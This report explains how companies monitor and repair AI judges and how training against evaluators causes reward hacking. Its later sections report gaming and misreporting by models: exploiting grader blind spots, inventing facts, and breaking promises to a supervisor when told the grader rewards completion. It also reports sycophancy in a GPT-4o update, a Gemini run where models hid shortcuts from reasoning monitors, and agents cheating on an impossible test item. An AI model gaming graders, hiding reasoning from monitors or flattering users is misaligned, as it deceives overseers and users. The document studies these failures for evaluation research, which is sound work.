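| The documents the judge consulted, as they stood that day | Telling a judging error from an outdated fact |
| The wording of the criteria and prompt, the model version and its settings | Finding every verdict that a faulty version gave |
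| The judge's raw output, with a separate verdict for each criterion | Fixing errors in how software read or combined the verdicts |
| Every later correction, with its author and reason | Reversing a correction that was itself wrong |
| What the verdict decided | Finding the customers, releases or training data it affected |

The documents matter because the right verdict can depend on facts that change. Luo and Gao describe how all of Meta's judges get their facts about a business from a single versioned store. Without it, two judges could assess the same conversation against different price lists. Meta also keeps the rules for combining verdicts separate from the judges. If a rule is wrong, engineers can correct it and recalculate the results from the stored verdicts without rerunning any judge.

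Existing software covers much of the table. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), records each item's input, output, target answer and score, along with the model's details. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, someone who edits a score can record their name and reason, and the tool keeps the original value and recalculates the totals. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains how to run a different judge on stored outputs. By default, Inspect adds the new scores and keeps the old ones.

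Keeping a model's outputs makes grading errors easier to correct, because judging an answer usually takes much less computing than producing it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study of whether chatbots give in when users push back, used hours of computing to produce its conversations but could regrade them in minutes, with about 1,000 judge calls per model. In an early run, a bug in the program that read the judge's output gave a very small model a perfect initial score on a trivia test. The recorded verdicts were 190 "correct", 10 "retracted" and none "incorrect". The researchers fixed the program and regraded the stored conversations.

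The company also has to work out how far back the fault goes. If the judge passed its anchor check on 1 March and failed on 15 March, the fault began between those dates. Engineers can audit a sample from 8 March to see which half of the period to search next, and repeat this until they find the starting date. If a prompt edit caused the fault, they can look up the date in the log.

When a judge is replaced, rescoring only some of the old items can be enough. After replacing the older Qwen judge, Zhang and Yang compared ways of choosing the top 30% of proposals without rescoring them all. They measured how closely each selection matched the one from full rescoring, where 1 is a perfect match. The old scores gave 0.78, and calibrating them on the anchors gave 0.83. Combining 80 to 150 calls to the new judge with statistical estimates for the remaining proposals gave 0.90 to 0.94.

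Engineers can recalculate a dashboard with new verdicts, but this doesn't undo the decisions that the old verdicts caused. If customers received a wrong answer about a refund, engineers can use the log to find them and write to them.

### Netflix's weekly check

Netflix uses judges to screen short explanations of why it recommends a title. Most compare the title with something the member has watched. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which evaluated hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week. Three judges each apply one pass/fail criterion. If an explanation fails, the model that wrote it receives the judge's stated reason and gets up to three more attempts. Netflix drops any explanation that still fails.

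Every week, human raters judge a sample of about 300 explanations. It includes explanations that passed at once, passed after revision or never passed, and it leans towards newly added titles, where a judge is most likely to go wrong. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority verdict becomes the reference label. Netflix then scores the judge and every rater against those labels, and raises an alarm if:

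judge's score < raters' average − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

The rule applies separately to the share of bad explanations the judge catches, the share of good ones it passes, and how often it rejects a bad one for the same reason the raters did. It also applies separately to new titles.

Suppose three raters score 96%, 93% and 90%. Their average is 93% and the standard deviation is 3 points, so the alarm sounds if the judge scores below 87%. In a harder week, they might score 95%, 85% and 75%. The average drops to 85%, the standard deviation rises to 10 points, and the judge can score as low as 65% without setting off the alarm. Kong and colleagues intended this because they didn't want to penalise the judge for cases that people also find hard.

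However, a careless rater can lower the limit just as hard cases do. If two raters score 95% and 94% and a third scores 70%, the limit drops to about 58%, although the first two found the sample easy. Adding a fixed minimum would prevent this.

The rule is also harder for the judge to meet because each rater helps decide the majority label and the judge does not. If three raters and the judge were all right 85% of the time and made independent mistakes, each rater would match the majority 87% of the time and the judge only 81%. Comparing each rater with the other raters' labels would remove the raters' advantage.

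### Re-tuning on reasons

An alarm at Netflix leads to a re-tuning of the judge's rubric, which works in a loop:

1. The judge applies the current rubric to examples that people have already labelled. People have also written down why each bad example fails.
2. Where the judge and the person both rejected an explanation, a second model checks whether they gave the same reason.
3. A third model reads the wrong verdicts, along with the right verdicts that had the wrong reason, and proposes a new rubric.
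4. After several rounds, the system keeps the rubric that scored best on separate examples. Catching bad explanations counts three times as much as passing good ones or giving the right reason.

The judge's reasons matter because the writing model uses them to revise its draft. Suppose an explanation wrongly calls a thriller a comedy, and the judge rejects it for being too long. The verdict is right, but the next draft will be shorter and still call the thriller a comedy.

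Kong and colleagues compared this method with one that used only the verdicts, repeating the test on eight splits of the data. On one criterion, the judge tuned on reasons caught more bad explanations but also rejected more good ones. On another, tuning on verdicts alone produced only rubrics that were worse than the original, so the system kept roughly the original, while tuning on reasons improved it. On the third, the judge was already close to its best, and the methods did equally well. The model that compares reasons agreed with human raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs, but it comes from the same model family as the judge, so the two may make some of the same mistakes.

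A person has to approve any new rubric before it goes live, and Netflix keeps the old one in case it needs to roll back. This repair process hasn't been tested on live traffic because no alarm has triggered it. The judge stayed within the limit on every measure throughout a five-week test with tens of millions of members, which is mildly reassuring about the judge.

The human raters also kept finding problems that hardly affected the scores, such as comparisons between two stand-up specials with similar tags but very different cultural settings. Some explanations met every criterion and were still confusing. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines, which both the raters and the judge use. Sharing guidelines keeps the raters and the judge consistent, but a mistake in the guidelines would mislead both without triggering the alarm.

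### Meta's audits

In Luo and Gao's system for Meta, an automated judge and a human rater independently label conversations between businesses' chatbots and customers, and a stronger reviewer settles disagreements. Depending on the reviewer's decision, Meta may correct the rater, rewrite the guideline or improve the judge. Meta calls its collections of approved labels golden sets.

The system separates two kinds of failure. In a model failure, the chatbot could have given a good answer but didn't, and Meta can fix the problem. In an information gap, the business never supplied the necessary facts, and only the business can add them. Auditors measured the judges' net detection rate for both kinds.

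| Audit | Model failures | Information gaps |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Last reported | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human comparison at the last audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

The judges had been in production for over a year by their first audit, and their verdicts on model failures were no better than chance. Luo and Gao report that the measurements for the individual judges had all looked acceptable.

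The final result of a system that combines several judges needs its own audit, even when every judge has passed its own test, because the system can be less accurate than its parts. Suppose eight judges each look for a different kind of model failure, catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 10% of conversations without it, and the system reports a failure if any judge flags one. If their errors are independent, the system will flag 57% of conversations with no failure and 86% of those with one. Each judge has a net detection rate (detection rate minus false-flag rate) of 0.60, but the combined system's is only 0.29.

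Luo and Gao also compared judges alone and people alone with a process that combined them. Each had to decide whether the chatbot had completed the customer's task. Precision is the share of "completed" verdicts that were right, and recall is the share of completed tasks that the reviewers recognised. The net detection rates in the last column can be calculated from the other three figures.

| | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Net detection rate |
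|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A, judge | 66.7% | 53.8% | 75.6% | 0.40 |
| Chatbot A, people | 51.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% | 0.38 |
| Chatbot A, combined | 71.4% | 76.9% | 82.1% | 0.62 |
| Chatbot B, judge | 55.8% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 0.46 |
| Chatbot B, people | 56.1% | 51.4% | 75.0% | 0.36 |
| Chatbot B, combined | 67.6% | 71.4% | 81.7% | 0.57 |

The combined process did best for both chatbots, which makes sense if people and judges make different mistakes. But the samples may have been small. Luo and Gao give no sample sizes or confidence intervals, and the percentages for chatbot A would fit a sample of 78 conversations. In that case, the combined process would have gotten 64 right and the judge 59.

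Meta used the same system to manage its human reviewers. Tests on golden sets every two weeks led to more than 70 reviewer reallocations. Meta also investigated sudden declines in reviewers' results. After these investigations, the share of failed conversations that reviewers caught on one product recovered from 0.58 to 0.80, and their recall for information gaps on another rose from 0.24 to 0.81. The investigations may not account for all of this improvement, because they start when results are unusually bad and some recovery would be likely anyway. Recall can also rise because reviewers flag more of everything, and Luo and Gao don't report false positives for these cases.

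### Why Meta's results can't show what worked

Auditors tracked the judges and the human reviewers for one chatbot in one region continuously for four and a half months. The judges' net detection rate rose by 0.55 on model failures and by 0.17 to 0.28 on three other measures. The human reviewers improved by 0.11 to 0.16.

During the same months, Meta revised its guidelines, released new judges, trained its raters and changed the audit sample. Any of these could have raised the figures. Clearer guidelines, for instance, would help both people and judges even if the new judges were no better than the old ones. Reviewers also revised some reference labels, and there was no comparison group without the changes.

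A company with good records could separate some of these effects by running the old and new judges on the same stored conversations and comparing both with the same labels. Any difference would then come from the judge. Luo and Gao don't report such a test.

The improvement also stopped. Over the next ten weeks, the readings barely changed, except that the judges lost 0.07 on information gaps, about two-fifths of their earlier gain. After that, the human reviewers' labels no longer differed from the auditors' on any measure. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect, because the auditors' labels can't reveal the reviewers' mistakes if the two always agree.

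### PromptOps and the timing of repairs

In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) tested automatic re-tuning in a controlled experiment. Before changing a judge's prompt, their system chooses when to re-tune, which past records to use and which method to apply.

The judges rated chatbot messages from online shopping conversations on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured how far each rating was from the average of three human ratings. In each run of 500 messages, the system by default re-tuned after messages 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. It wrote new prompts from the records collected since the last re-tuning and tested them on the batch before those. An alternative rule uses all the records so far.

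The researchers tried five methods, alone and in combination. One has a stronger model write 12 new rubrics and keeps the best, or the old one if none is better. Two others keep the instructions unchanged and search for the most useful examples to include in the prompt. GEPA repeatedly revises the prompt after a model reviews past errors, and SIMBA adds rules and examples drawn from past cases.

After message 214, the mix of human scores changed abruptly. The table gives results for two of the three kinds of change. Each figure is the median reduction in error compared with a prompt that was not re-tuned, so a negative figure means re-tuning made the judge worse.

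| Judge and method | Kind of change | Before it | Just after it | After the next re-tuning | After the last re-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, new rubrics | Low–First | 58% | −12% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA then examples | Low–First | 51% | 21% | 26% | 27% |
| Gemma 4, SIMBA | Low–First | 59% | 31% | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, new rubrics | Split | 55% | −78% | −106% | 36% |
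| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA then examples | Split | 57% | 14% | 24% | 19% |
| Gemma 4, SIMBA | Split | 53% | 29% | 47% | 52% |

By the end, every method the researchers carried forward to this test was better than leaving the prompt alone. But the methods that did best before the change were not always the safest after it. In the fourth row, the judge's error was already much larger than the untuned prompt's, and the next re-tuning more than doubled it.

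The choice of records may partly explain this. At message 265, the system wrote new rubrics using messages 164 to 265, half of which came after the change. It then tested them on messages 96 to 163, all from before the change, and so picked the rubric best suited to the old traffic. By message 417, half of the test batch came from after the change, and the judge recovered. Kleinkop and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can't fully account for the result, because other methods did better with the same records.

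No method was best in every test. In the tests with a change, GEPA followed by a search for examples had the lowest median error with GPT-5.4-nano, while SIMBA did best with Gemma 4. Using more tokens didn't reliably help. In the tests without a change, a larger SIMBA setting used 26.3 million tokens with Gemma 4 and was no better than one that used 18.7 million. Only two of the 23 settings offered a good trade-off between cost and accuracy with both judges.

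The researchers also tried re-tuning whenever the average error over the latest 20 or 50 messages reached a limit, instead of on a schedule. They tested this only with GPT-5.4-nano and one kind of change.

| When to re-tune | GEPA, average error | New rubrics, average error |
|---|---|---|
| Last 20 messages, limit 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Last 20 messages, limit 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Last 50 messages, limit 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
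| Last 50 messages, limit 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Fixed schedule | 0.55 or 0.59 | 0.53 |

The paper gives two figures for GEPA on the fixed schedule. Reacting quickly worked best, but the advantage may come from re-tuning more often rather than at better moments. The average error was close to 0.5 throughout, so it would exceed a limit of 0.4 much of the time. With a window of 20 messages, the system could re-tune up to 25 times in a run, compared with six times on the fixed schedule.

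These experiments also had ideal feedback, with three human ratings available at once for every message. Netflix, by contrast, gets ratings for about 300 explanations a week out of hundreds of thousands. With so few ratings, a company would take longer to notice a change and have less data for re-tuning. Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the system to be ready for production.

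### How the three systems compare

| | Netflix | Meta | PromptOps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Majority of at least three raters | Independent labels, with escalation and audits | Average of three ratings for every item |
| What prompts a repair | The judge falls too far below the raters | Low fidelity in an audit, or a disagreement | A schedule or a limit on recent errors |
| What can change | The rubric and the guidelines | The judge, the guidelines and the raters | The judge's prompt |
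| Check before release | Human approval | Test on a fixed set of expert-approved labels | Automatic test on recent records |
| Evidence about repairs | Offline tests only | Improvement in service, cause unknown | Controlled tests with ideal feedback |

All three repeatedly compare the judge with human labels and can revise its instructions without retraining its weights. They differ most in which causes of disagreement they allow for. PromptOps treats the human ratings as correct, so if the raters had drifted, it would tune the judge to match them. Meta's process can also trace a disagreement to the rater or the guideline. This requires more skilled people, but it avoids making an accurate judge worse by tuning it to match wrong labels.

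The three also provide complementary evidence. PromptOps can attribute an improvement to re-tuning but can't show that re-tuning would work when labels are scarce and late. Meta's results come from real use, but many things changed at once, so it is hard to tell what caused them. A trial would fill much of this gap if it sent some live traffic to a repaired judge and the rest to the old one, and the auditors didn't know which judge had handled each case.

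### Repairs that break good verdicts

A new prompt can correct some verdicts and spoil others, even when accuracy rises overall. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counted both effects when a model automatically rewrote prompts for legal, mathematical and other tasks:

net change = items fixed − items broken

churn = items fixed + items broken

On one set of multiple-choice questions, new prompts corrected 31 wrong answers and made 23 correct answers wrong, so 54 answers changed for a net gain of 8. In five of nine comparisons, the number of changed answers was at least five times the net change. A split of 31 to 23 is also weak evidence of improvement, since chance would produce one at least that uneven about a third of the time.

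Evaluators have the same problem as these question-answering prompts. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study by Ma and colleagues on models that detect toxic text. When providers updated the models, 10.9% of predictions changed from right to wrong. Of the updates that raised overall accuracy, 87.9% still made some correct predictions wrong.

Adding general advice to a prompt can also make a model perform worse. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added generic rules to the prompt of a small Qwen model that had to answer from documents and cite them. The number of test cases it passed fell from 26 of 30 to 9. Stricter instructions about output format improved results on a different task, data extraction, so a team that had tested only extraction would have missed the drop.

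Testing a repair on the examples that guided it overstates the improvement. Mitra and Mahmud's rewritten prompts raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the examples used to choose them, but by 5.2 points on unseen ones. Three of the 12 prompts that improved on the first set did worse on the second. When the researchers let the rewriting model see the test examples as a diagnostic, accuracy reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when the model couldn't see them.

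Before releasing a repaired judge, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same unseen items and read every verdict that changed from right to wrong. The kind of error matters as well as the number. If the judge decides which answers get through, passing a bad answer that it used to block may do more harm than blocking a good answer that it used to pass.

If a new prompt fixes answers about refunds but breaks answers about delivery, the company can use the new prompt for refunds and keep the old one for everything else. It will then have two prompts to maintain and audit, and will have to choose between them when a question involves both subjects.

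## Evaluators whose scores train the model

When a model trains on an evaluator's scores, it learns to give more of the answers that the evaluator scores too highly, as happened with the goblins in OpenAI's models. Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking. The evaluator's fidelity falls because it misjudges more of the answers it now receives, even though it would still give any particular answer the same score as before. A new product or a changed refund rule can also bring in answers that the evaluator misjudges, but only by chance, whereas training does so systematically because it favours whatever scores well.

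### The best of 100

The problem can appear without any training. Suppose a company's model writes 100 answers to each question, and the company sends the customer the highest-scoring one. One answer in each 100 exploits a blind spot in the evaluator, perhaps by confidently citing a policy that doesn't exist, and always gets the top score. The customer then receives that answer every time, even though the evaluator judges the other 99 correctly.

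Auditors who check random answers before selection will find that the evaluator is wrong about 1% of them. But the chance that a batch of 100 contains at least one of these bad answers is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

Whenever a batch contains a bad answer that the evaluator rates highly, the company picks that answer. Customers therefore get a bad answer to 63% of their questions, even though an audit found the evaluator to be 99% accurate.

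| Answers written per question | Bad answer sent, if 1 in 100 exploits the flaw | Bad answer sent, if 1 in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

An audit of 200 unselected answers would miss the rarer flaw altogether 82% of the time, while an audit of 200 answers the company had sent, each the best of 100, would contain about 19 examples of it. Audits therefore have to sample the current model's answers after selection.

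In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured the same effect on real programming problems. A small Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them, while hidden tests showed which ones worked. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points with one program per problem, and by 59 points when the judge chose from 16. Of the programs it chose, the judge passed about 88%, but only 29% worked, compared with 27% without selection.

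### From selection to training

How far reinforcement learning favours high-scoring answers depends on the penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If training reaches its ideal result, the odds of one kind of answer against all others change by a factor of:

e^(Δ/β)

Here Δ is how much higher that kind of answer scores, and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the bad answers start at 1 in 100 and score one point above everything else. With β = 0.2, their odds rise by a factor of e^5, or about 148, and they make up 60% of the model's answers. With β = 0.5, they make up only 7%. But the heavier penalty also limits real improvements, according to the same formula.

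Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) made the classic measurements in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*. They trained small reward models on the verdicts of a larger one, which stood in for human judgment, and then optimised a language model against the small ones. At first both scores rose. With more optimisation, the small models' scores kept rising while the larger model's score peaked and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the larger model's score followed this curve:

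gain = d × (a − b × d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and the gain peaks at d = a/(2b). The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the distribution of answers has changed. Picking the best of 100 answers gives a KL divergence of at most ln 100 − 0.99 ≈ 3.6, so d is at most about 1.9. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the "ground truth" in this study was itself a fixed reward model. The curves therefore show one model's scores diverging from another's, which is only indirect evidence about human judgment.

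A recent experiment found a plateau rather than a fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama models for 600 steps with an ordinary penalty, and used two larger reward models as the reference. They calculated how much of the rise in the training score had no counterpart in the reference score:

unbacked share = 1 − (rise in reference score / rise in training score)

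At the end of training, it was between 41% and 66%. In one run, it grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, and the reference score stopped improving at step 370. At least on average, further training was mostly wasted rather than harmful.

But the models had changed in ways that the average did not show. One reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and the other to displays of diligence. After training with the first, models invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97–100% of tests, up from 83–95%. After training with the second, they did so in only 17–30%, but they left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10–21%, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

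### Wrong answers that judges accept

Zhou also trained Qwen3 models on grade-school maths problems. The models judged their own solutions without an answer key, and training favoured the solutions they had accepted. Zhou measured true accuracy with an answer key hidden from both the model and the judge. On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the key, the judge's pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

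Other judges, which had played no part in the training, then scored the same model's answers from before and after it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Net detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, used in training | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, if all must accept | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

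None of these judges had changed, yet all of them became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Zhou had deliberately kept the models from reasoning before they answered, so most of their answers were wrong. That left room for a large gap between pass rate and accuracy, because the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the models could reason, they were right 84% of the time, so the gap could be at most 16 points, and it was 9. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that the model usually fails. Even on those tasks, pass rates don't always inflate. In a repetition with a Gemma model, they did so in three of five runs.

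In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained two small models with eight judges, in 12 combinations. The judges' acceptance rates rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded them, but the models' accuracy on unseen problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. One accepted solution correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. In the worst combination, the judge came to accept every answer while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

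Training on correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges caused its lack of progress when it trained on their scores. The smaller model didn't detectably improve with correct answers either, so its flat results are weaker evidence about the judges. Better judges limited the damage. Late in training, the strongest judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, and the others accepted 76–99%.

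### Loops without the effect

A decline under repeated judging can have causes other than overoptimization. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a Gemini model turn pictures of tables into web code and then revise each result seven times, using a judge's list of errors. Similarity to the correct table fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on 476 financial tables but barely changed on 272 tables from other documents.

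Kim then removed the judge's comments and told the model only to improve its work. On the 99 tables that both versions completed, the decline was the same size, so repeated rewriting had caused it, and the model had not learned to exploit the judge.

The judge's scores were a poor guide to which version of a table was best. Between 37% and 49% of differing versions had tied scores. Someone who knew the correct tables could have gained 0.019 on the financial set by picking the best version of each. Picking by the judge's score lost between 0.006 and 0.018, depending on how ties were broken.

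In their study of judge replacement, Zhang and Yang also looked for overoptimization in revision loops of six rounds and did not find it. Proposals that a model revised with a judge's feedback scored 0.06 higher than proposals it revised with generic advice (confidence interval −0.17 to 0.30). This is weak evidence of safety, because the test could rule out only effects above 0.26, which is close to the whole improvement of about 0.30 over six rounds. Six revisions along a single path also involve far less search than picking from 100 answers or training for hundreds of steps. The model had no memory of earlier rounds, so the result doesn't cover systems that accumulate a judge's comments.

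### Models that learn what the grader wants

In the studies so far, a model could exploit an evaluator without any beliefs about it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether training also makes models act on their beliefs about the grader. Such reward-seeking is hard to observe because, whenever the grader rewards what developers intend, a model pursuing a high score behaves the same as one pursuing the developers' intent.

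The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

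| Stage of OpenAI's o3 training | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The same tendency grew in a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, whose average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points after training that rewarded cheating on tests.

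The o3 versions came from a run without safety training, so these figures don't describe the released product. The trend also appeared on only some of the tasks. But it makes auditing harder, because if a model's behaviour depends on what it predicts the grader will reward, an audit it detects shows only how it behaves during audits. Audit items therefore have to look like ordinary work, for the same reason that gold items do when the evaluators are people.

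### GPT-4o and flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and the other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

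The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. It launched the update because of the favourable numbers, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, namely whether users liked the answers. A model trained to win thumbs-up ratings should do well in such a trial even if its advice is bad. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, but nobody had turned it into a number that could be weighed against the others.

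### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to check whether it has cheated. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google described a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. The run was small and did not produce any released model, according to Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

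During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less.

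Anyone monitoring the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, which is useful as evidence only while training does not target it.

### Fresh labels and a retrained reward model

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels on the current model's answers and retrain the reward model. The choice of answers to label matters. In the best-of-100 example, labeling 1,000 selected answers would yield about 630 examples of the flaw, compared with about 10 from 1,000 unselected answers.

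Retraining often has to be repeated, because after the flaw that raises the model's score the most is fixed, the model can still exploit the next one. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B with one set of rubrics for research papers. Its score on a newer set, which was not used in training, fell from 10.4 to 7.0. A second round that included the newer rubrics brought that score back to its starting level, and the model still did well on the older ones. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2025 study by Wolf and colleagues found that repeated retraining reduced overoptimization, but by less each round.

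Starting with a larger dataset helps. When Wang and colleagues picked the best of 64 answers, the unbacked share of the gain was 42% with a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. Using sixteen times as many comparisons reduced that share by about 60%.

Each round requires new labels and more training, with a delay while people do the labelling. New labels also don't help if the raters share the evaluator's blind spot. The thumbs-up ratings used in the GPT-4o update were fresh and came from real users, but they made the problem worse.

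### Held-out evaluators

A company can keep one evaluator out of training and selection and use it only to check the results, but that evaluator may make the same errors as the others. Zhou trained a model to satisfy three judges from different families at once. A fourth judge, never part of the reward, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%. All four judged how plausible an answer looked, so the fourth tended to accept wrong answers that the other three accepted. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that selection, training and prompt tuning can all exploit the same errors.

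A held-out evaluator is more useful if it relies on different evidence, such as hidden tests or a known answer. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) compared a system for proposing scientific hypotheses before and after tuning to a judge's score. The judge rated the tuned system's hypotheses as more novel, but records of real results showed that, within one common type of claim, the share that were true fell for two of three models (from 65% to 49% and from 89% to 52%). The records showed this drop more plainly than any judge could have, though this was a single tuning run.

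Zhou found a way to get more independent verdicts from the same judge. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the answer, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer. A stricter version, in which the judge never saw the candidate answer, accepted none of about 380 wrong answers when used as the reward during training.

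Requiring a judge to commit to its own answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answers are definite enough to compare. The smallest judge became less reliable under this requirement because most of its own programs were wrong. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) makes this its main objection to the method, though its author is founding a company that assesses evaluators.

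Including an impossible test item is a safeguard that takes much less work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes AI agents that reported passing all 47 items in a test of contract analysis. One item was accidentally impossible to pass honestly, which revealed that the agents had cheated. In a clean environment without tools, the same agent skill scored 68%. An impossible item catches only models that cheat on it, so it can't replace a proper audit.

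A good held-out evaluator is usually expensive because it needs experts, hidden tests or known answers. Holding labels back also means the company can't use them to improve the model.

### When to stop training

Training can stop early with little loss if someone knows when to stop. In the run where the reference score levelled off at step 370, the last 230 steps could have been skipped. But to find that point, Wang and colleagues used reward models to score answers to 500 prompts every ten steps, or 30,000 answers in all. A company that relied on people to score answers would have to check less often and might notice the plateau late.

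An alarm based on the first sign of exploitation can also stop training too soon. In 33 of Haosen Wang's 42 runs, the judge began accepting many more wrong answers before accuracy on the training problems peaked. Much of the later rise in accuracy came from the model giving its usual answers more consistently, but some companies would still value the improvement.

Limiting how far the model may move from its starting point requires no labels, but an evaluator can already make serious errors near that point, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 answers moves the distribution only slightly and still returns the bad answer 63% of the time.

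Sometimes there is no good point at which to stop training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with a score for surface features, including citations and legal jargon. The score climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero throughout, so stopping earlier would not have helped. The researchers designed the score to be superficial, so the size of the gap isn't typical.

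### Whether training on an audit spoils it

Auditors' verdicts are usually better than the reward model's scores, so it is tempting to train on them too. Wang and colleagues tested this. A training answer normally received the reward model's score, but with probability p an audit replaced it with:

R = reference score − F × max(0, excess − τ)

The excess is how far the reward model's score is above the reference score, τ is a tolerance, and F sets the size of the fine. Except in a test without fines, p × F was fixed at 1 for random audits, so rarer audits carried heavier fines. Separate judge models then compared the final answers with those of the starting model.

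| Audits during training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| 2% of answers, F = 50 | 67.2% |
| 5%, F = 20 | about 71% |
| 5%, no fine | 68.0% |
| 20%, F = 5 | 71.4% |
| Suspicious answers only, F = 20 | 73.1% |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large fines, partly because a few very large fines made training erratic. Targeting suspicious answers gave the best result, but 8.2% of answers were audited instead of the planned 5%, so the benefit per audit was about the same as for random audits. The model may also have learned to stay just below the threshold for a targeted audit, though the evidence was statistically weak.

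Auditing 5% of the run's 307,200 answers would be a heavy burden for human auditors. They would have to judge 15,360 answers, which would take 1,280 hours at five minutes each.

Training on the audits made them a less reliable measure. When 2% of answers were audited, the unbacked share, calculated from the reference score, fell from 41% to 20%, but the separate judges' scores showed almost no improvement. The researchers had expected the reference score to stop being neutral once it was used in training, so they relied on the separate judges.

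An audit loses accuracy more slowly when engineers use it only to choose between versions of a model. Suppose they audit 200 answers from each of 20 versions, all with a true defect rate of 10%. By luck, the best-looking version will typically show a rate of about 6%. If they release that version and report the 6%, they repeat the best-of-100 mistake on a smaller scale. Auditing 200 new answers from the chosen version would correct the figure.

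A company can train on some audits if it holds out others that cover different items and preferably use a different kind of evidence. Once engineers have used the held-out audits many times, they can move them into the training data and pay for a new set.

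## Who checks the auditors

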